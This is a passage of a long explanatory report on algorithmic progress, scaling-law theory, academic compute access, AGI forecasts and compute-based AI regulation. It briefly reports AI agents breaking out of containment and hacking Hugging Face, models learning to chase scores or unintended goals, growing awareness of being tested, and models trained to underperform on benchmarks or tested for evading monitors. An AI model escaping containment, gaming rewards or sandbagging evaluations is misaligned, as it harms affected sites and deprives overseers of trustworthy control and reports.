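| Transformer (2017) | Relies on attention alone to relate tokens to one another | Google, with one author from the University of Toronto |
| State-space models (S4, 2021; Mamba, 2023) | Read text with a memory of fixed size | Stanford; Carnegie Mellon and Princeton |
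| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | Stanford, University at Buffalo |
| Direct preference optimization (2023) | Trains a model on people's preferences without reinforcement learning | Stanford, Chan Zuckerberg Biohub |

FlashAttention speeds up a model's attention calculations without changing what the model learns. For a text of 10,000 tokens, one attention head can calculate up to 100 million relevance scores. Older programs wrote all of them to the chip's main memory and read them back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. FlashAttention works through the scores in blocks that fit into a much faster memory on the chip, and never stores the full table of scores.

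Direct preference optimization came out of algebra. Developers used to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's predicted scores. The Stanford team proved that one simple loss has the same ideal solution:

loss = −ln σ(b × [ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the answer people preferred and l is the one they rejected. The model gives them probabilities p(w) and p(l), and p₀ is the probability before this training. The constant b controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Training makes w more likely relative to l and doesn't require a second model.

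The table shows that university teams could produce methods that the largest developers wanted, at least until 2023. It can't show how often they do so because, like Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson", its entries were chosen after they had succeeded. A list of company inventions that included the Chinchilla scaling law and large-scale reasoning training would be just as impressive. No such list can include methods that companies keep secret.

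Credit for a single method, such as attention, is also hard to divide. The Montreal team added attention to a translation network that still processed text one word at a time. Google's researchers kept attention but removed the word-by-word processing, which let them train on many tokens at once and made far larger models practical.

### How far behind are universities in computing power?

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among those that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, the share produced by university laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts one notable model of any size from academia in 2025, and 87 from industry. A model can qualify as notable by setting a record, which favours developers with the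 most chips, but the change is too large to be only an effect of the definition.

Money is the main reason, but not the only one. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a large cluster needs specialist engineers, while doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams. Many academics also prefer questions that don't need much computing.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers, recruited through social media and word of mouth. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The paper also calculated that four A100 chips could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, using the original training recipe with better software settings. The model's developers had used 64 chips for three days, so the total would fall from 192 chip-days to 72. At 40%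 of their peak speed, the same four A100s would need more than 6,000 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Because of this gap, fewer people check why a method works. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions. People credited its success to its new training objective, and only about three years later did controlled experiments show that the objective had contributed less than they thought. Google ran those experiments, so universities were too poorly equipped, or too uninterested, to do even this.

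However, more computing power doesn't guarantee better science. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers with more computing behind them tend to get more citations, but this correlation can't show whether the computing or the researchers were responsible. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, reaches the conclusion in its title.

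### What public programmes provide

The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Its pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). More than 25 private partners take part, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR permanently, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure every eight hours. The award pays for a portal, training and support, not for a large new computer.

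At the same time, ordinary research grants have become harder to get. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Shared computers mostly help universities that are already strong. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national systems.

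The UK has a larger public cluster than most. Its AI Research Resource has about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, unchanged since July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). If each Nvidia chip is about as fast as an H100, the Bristol machine would take a year and a half to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even if nobody else used it. The technology department, DSIT (2026), plans to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

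The EU is planning on a bigger scale. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes 19 existing or planned "AI factories" and invites bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with more than €20 billion of private investment expected. Industry would lead the gigafactories, and universities would share them with companies. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists a final deadline of 4 February, so the gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

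Governments' and universities' share of AI supercomputing performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, according to the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total and probably misses more company machines than public ones, so the true public share may be lower.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

Good theory can replace some experiments, such as those used to choose the learning rate, the size of each adjustment in training. A developer can't afford to try ten learning rates on its largest model. It could try them on a small one, but the best rate depends on the model's size. In one test, widening a network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer shifted the best learning rate by about a factor of ten.

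*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, explains why this happens and how to prevent it. Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from n units. Before training, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n, and the usual starting values allow for this. A training step then adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. These changes don't cancel, so their combined effect grows with n. A step that changes the output by a sensible amount in a network with 100 units can change it 100 times as much in one with 10,000.

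The remedy, called maximal update parametrization, scales each layer's starting values and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that a training step has about the same effect in a network of any width. With Adam, for example, a developer who makes the network 32 times wider divides the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers by 32. The first and last layers follow other rules. The base learning rate from the small network then also works in the large one.

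The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. The theory covers only width. Experiments with transformers suggest that the settings also carry over to deeper networks and longer training, with some exceptions, but settings that stop a model from memorising its data don't transfer. The method doesn't show which architecture to choose, but it does make comparisons between architectures fairer.

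### Can theory explain scaling laws?

Developers found scaling laws by experiment and relied on them for years without knowing where the exponents come from. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called the causes of these laws poorly understood and listed at least three competing explanations.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two situations. If a developer keeps enlarging a model without adding data, the loss approaches a floor, and each doubling of the model's size halves the remaining distance. This exponent of 1 follows from fairly general mathematics. If only data is scarce, the exponent depends on the data. The training examples are like points spread over a surface with d dimensions. Halving the gaps between them takes twice as many points on a line, but about a thousand times as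 many in ten dimensions. A network has to estimate what lies in the gaps, so it improves slowly when d is large. The predicted exponent is n/d, with n at least 4.

The value of d can't be looked up. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) worked backwards from a measured exponent of 0.54 for a chemistry model and got at least 7.4 dimensions. The same calculation for text gives about 11 dimensions with the corrected Chinchilla constants and about 42 with the exponent from 2020. The theory explains why there is a power law, but not how steep it is without a separate measurement of d. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) likewise finds that such exponents depend on details of the data and the model.

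Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead, assuming that knowledge comes in separate chunks and that a network learns the most frequently used chunks first. Suppose the k-th most common chunk has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). Once the network has learned the first m chunks, the loss from the missing ones is proportional to m^−a. If the number of chunks a network can hold grows with its size, loss follows a scaling law with exponent a. A network can learn each chunk suddenly, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many chunks. This is an attractive explanation of why new abilities seem to appear without warning, but nobody can use it to predict when a given ability will arrive without knowing how often text requires that ability.

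The model also makes a prediction that seems to be wrong. If a network must see a chunk some minimum number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be a/(1+a), which is smaller than the exponent for size. In both the 2020 results and the corrected Chinchilla fit, the data exponent is larger, but those fits are too uncertain to refute the model.

In the chunk model and several others, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found power-law scaling even in networks trained on random walks that had no power law built in.

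Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), who work at universities in Italy, Switzerland and the US, were the first to predict a scaling exponent for real text from the text itself, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument needs only two measurements. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−c. When a model sees n earlier tokens, the uncertainty about the next token that more context could still remove shrinks as n^−u. In a sample of P tokens, random noise has a size of about P^−½, so a model can detect links only up to a distance of P^(1/2c), where n^−c equals P^−½. Substituting that distance for n in n^−u gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−u/2c).

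| Text | u | c | Predicted exponent, u/2c | Reducible loss removed by 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

Small transformers trained on these texts improved at close to the predicted rates, with no constants adjusted to fit the results. However, the tests covered links spanning only a few dozen tokens, while leading models process more than 100,000 at once.

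This theory suggests that many deep architectures share one exponent, set by the text. If so, a new design would save a constant factor at every size, and its advantage would not grow with more data. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seems to be evidence against this, though they measured compute rather than data, and the LSTM may belong to a different class. Cagnetta and colleagues think an undiscovered class of architectures could have a better exponent, but their theory doesn't provide a way to find one.

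### A public race with small models

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can discover without a large computer. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, set up the public contest in 2024. Entrants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the shortest time, using eight H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, the optimiser and almost anything else about the training, and they publish their code.

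The starting point was a version of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. A winning run costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour, but the labour costs far more. According to The Decoder, METR later estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate the whole improvement would have taken about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

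The most important invention was Muon, an optimiser for the large tables of parameters inside a network. An ordinary training step changes such a table mainly in a few directions. Muon evens out the step so that all directions count about equally. It uses a few quick matrix multiplications to approximate a calculation that would be slow to do exactly. Jordan drew on theoretical work by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT to design it.

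METR (2026) classified all 77 records in April, with help from Claude. Most of the progress came from fairly simple changes, with shallow and moderate ideas together producing about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and new inventions only 1.6-fold. But inventions became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records (Muon) to a third of the later ones. Many improvements from mid-2025 had appeared only in the contest's own code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

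Four records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but it rated most recent human records the same way. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. In one case, the agent discovered that the software had ignored a setting for months. Prime Intellect, a company that ran its own agents on the task about 10,000 times, found that they were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of such contributions favour successes.

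Muon is the best evidence that gains from the contest can transfer, because the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. Most of the other ideas have not been tested this way, and some probably help only tiny models on short training runs. Much of the speedup also comes from using more of the chips' capacity. METR cites two analyses in which the arithmetic needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. That is roughly a 25-fold to 40-fold fall in total, far less than the 700-fold fall in training time.

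### Can universities still make a difference?

Universities have a good record of supporting ideas that took decades to prove useful, most obviously neural networks. Companies can also pursue long-term research, but they usually move their researchers to whatever works now.

Academics also publish their work. Stanford HAI reports that the developers of 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 didn't release the training code. Companies accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, probably because they publish less, not because their research got worse. Open work can spread quickly. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer, and the linear attention in its later models builds on a method from MIT and Nvidia.

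Secrecy makes academic work harder, though. A student who beats the best published method may have rediscovered something that Anthropic has used for two years. Companies also hire many of the people who could help universities catch up. Jared Kaplan was in the physics department at Johns Hopkins when he worked on the theory of scaling laws with Bahri, and Jordan went to OpenAI after inventing Muon. Training such people may be the universities' most valuable contribution, but universities lose a teacher each time one of them leaves.

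The more serious problem is that some methods prove useful only in large runs. About half of the improvements Barnett studied would have been possible on hardware near the upper end of what academics told Khandelwal and colleagues they could use. The other half required more computing power. If AI agents become better at inventing methods, universities will also lose some of their advantage in ideas that need little computing power, because a company can run thousands of agents at once.

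Public computers could help most with experiments between these extremes. They are far too small to compete with a leading developer, but they could test whether a new architecture's advantage grows with scale. The Bristol machine could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in about 13 hours. A few such tests a year would take little of its time, and the results would be open to anyone, unlike those of a company's internal tests.

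## What follows for AGI forecasts and for rules based on compute?

Forecasters who think AGI depends mainly on compute can predict when it will arrive. They estimate how much effective compute AGI would take, then project the growth of effective compute to find the year it will reach that amount.

### Forecasts built on compute

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Nobody had built an AGI, so Cotra used biology to estimate a range for the computation needed to train one. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. At the other extreme, Cotra put the work done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the probability to estimates in between, which were based on training a network about as powerful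 as a brain. After projecting hardware prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra arrived at a median date of 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two years later Cotra moved the date to 2040.

The lowest of these requirements was clearly too low, since DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute and isn't an AGI. But the remaining range is very wide, so the forecast date for AGI depends heavily on how a forecaster spreads probability across it.

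Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress in chips and software, which brings full automation closer. Davidson's central guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in about three years.

Davidson's 10³⁶ is convenient for seeing how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, each FLOP is now worth 3⁶, or 729, of the old ones, so the run counts as 7.3 × 10²⁹. At sixfold a year it counts as 4.7 × 10³¹. If training compute then keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year in the first case and 30-fold in the second. Leaving out Davidson's feedback, the wait from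 the end of 2026 would be:

| Requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Growth in training compute | Wait at threefold progress | Wait at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 5× a year | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 5× a year | 5.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 5× a year | 6.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 1.5× a year | 9.4 years | 4.5 years |

These figures aren't predictions, because 10³⁶ is only a guess. The rate of algorithmic progress affects them twice, once for the years since 2020 and again for the years ahead. It matters most in the last row, where spending stops rising and training runs grow only because computing gets cheaper.

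Researchers who think AGI needs a new architecture would reject the first column. If LeCun is right, no amount of compute will turn a language model into AGI, and forecasters would have to estimate when the new architecture will be discovered instead. A 10% chance of discovery each year gives even odds within about six and a half years. AGI would arrive only once both the discovery and enough compute to use it were available.

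Forecasters can also extend a trend in what models can do, which avoids guessing a requirement. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting how well AI agents will perform, with possible inputs including compute and a model's release date. A trend over time reflects everything that has improved, which is useful as long as it all keeps improving. But it doesn't show what would happen if growth in computing power slowed.

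### What if the growth in compute slows?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast an agent's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks the agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

In their model of algorithmic progress, described earlier, steady growth in experimental compute soon makes algorithms improve at a rate proportional to that growth. This gives

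growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

The equation holds only if γ stays the same as models grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the models differ in size but not much in method. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. A constant γ fitted quite well over four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

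They then used OpenAI's projection that growth in its computing budget will slow from about 2028. On that assumption, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

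The forecast depends on the assumption that a shortage of researchers doesn't hold algorithms back. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that this rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Accounting for growth in human staff changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

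AI researchers could change it much more, because their number needn't grow at the pace of hiring. The paper's figures imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year and training compute slightly less than fourfold. This table uses those figures to show how long the time horizon would take to double under three assumptions:

| Algorithmic progress | Compute grows as before | Compute growth halves, to about 2× a year |
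|---|---|---|
| Follows compute, as in the paper | 7 months | 14 months |
| Stays at 3.5× a year regardless | 7 months | 9 months |
| Becomes twice as fast (12× a year) regardless | 5 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the time horizon would grow faster than it did before 2026 even though compute growth had slowed. This is worth taking seriously because METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. But if Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments explain much of that acceleration, part of the acceleration would fade in a slowdown. The projected slowdown hasn't begun, so nobody can check the forecast yet. Also, an agent that can do a month of programming isn't necessarily an AGI.

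### Why do laws use compute thresholds?

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

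Lawmakers like rules based on compute because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford the roughly $140 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

However, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules largely assume more advanced AI will come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning. SB 53 does count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the compute a finished model uses while it works, so a company can get better results from the same model without coming any closer to the threshold.

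Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in two years with a ninth of the compute, and the law would not apply. To keep covering models of that ability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

### Should the threshold be 10²⁵?

Anthropic backed SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, IT之家 reports. Sam McCandlish explained why in December, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish argued that compute is a weaker measure of frontier progress than outsiders assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.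 McCandlish therefore wants rules to depend also on what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that it was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models and could burden smaller developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his earlier complaint that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

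Sacks has a point about cost, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. But Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the claim that leading models are all far above the threshold. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks had in mind.

The two sides also want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to cover only the leading companies should rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to cover any model with a dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. No fixed number can do both for long. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or 15 months if they become six times as efficient, and DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below it. A fixed number also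 favours efficient developers, who can build a stronger model without crossing it. McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report a 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the 10²⁶ compute threshold. But SB 53 also defines reportable incidents largely by the harm they cause, so a model above that threshold can cause an alarming incident that its developer needn't report.

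Other proposals would cover more than the single training run, which accounts for a small part of a leading company's spending on compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. Some safety research and product development would be exempt, but doubtful cases would count as capabilities work because companies would have a reason to relabel such work as exempt. The limit would cover the experiments developers run to find better algorithms, though regulators would need to see a lot of a company's internal work.

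California may move in this direction. In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also recommended letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding and would need legislation.

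### A limit on loss instead

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better method. OpenAI published the proposal with its loss figures in November 2026. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

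Pachocki worries that AI could make discoveries about pretraining, perhaps in 2027, as suddenly as it did in mathematics, and that safety research wouldn't keep up. The mathematical results began at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing which ones. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate METR fitted to OpenAI's 2026 figures, or almost three years at the earlier rate.

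The proposal has some support outside OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Cotra as calling loss a natural metric for setting limits. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that loss was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone. The employee's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

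Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic that a limit on loss wouldn't be enough. Because loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家, Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally try to lower their loss, but under a limit they would want it to look high. A company could leave out training text that resembles the test and teach the missing skills later.

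Kaplan's third objection is that the limit could make models less safe. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to chase a high score or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that newer models are also more aware of being tested, so this is only weak evidence that more pretraining makes models safer.

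Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses gains from reasoning, that companies' figures are hard to compare, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The proposal also mentions "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. The two differ more over what should come first. Kaplan would combine several measures:

- scores on broad benchmarks after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
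- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking of how much AI speeds up research;
- outside auditors working inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one.

Benchmark scores would show the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which loss did not. But they can mislead too, because a developer who wants a low score could test the model badly or train it to underperform. The scores also come late, since the company already has the model by the time an auditor finds that it is dangerous.

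### What can inspectors check?

Measuring loss or benchmark scores requires access to the right model, which rival governments may not trust each other to provide. Chips are easier to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could count them in known data centres and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. The operator would keep a record of what the chips did, and inspectors could rerun some of the work on a computer both sides trust. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a secret training run.

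Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Most of their other methods need years of development.

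Compute is easier to monitor than algorithms, which is the best argument for keeping it in the rules even though it measures ability poorly. A government can inspect chips without knowing which algorithms they run, whereas a new algorithm can spread in a short document or in one researcher's memory.

Better algorithms still make the inspectors' job harder. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient over a year, the same site could then train an equally capable model in about six months. If they became six times as efficient, it would need about three. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites, and Scher and Thiergart already worry that a government could spread a secret run across several small ones.

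backslashN therefore called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some plans would even publish new algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods found since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. On Nesov's guess, the site with 5,000 chips is still too slow to be an immediate worry, but a further year or two of progress at the same rate would change that.
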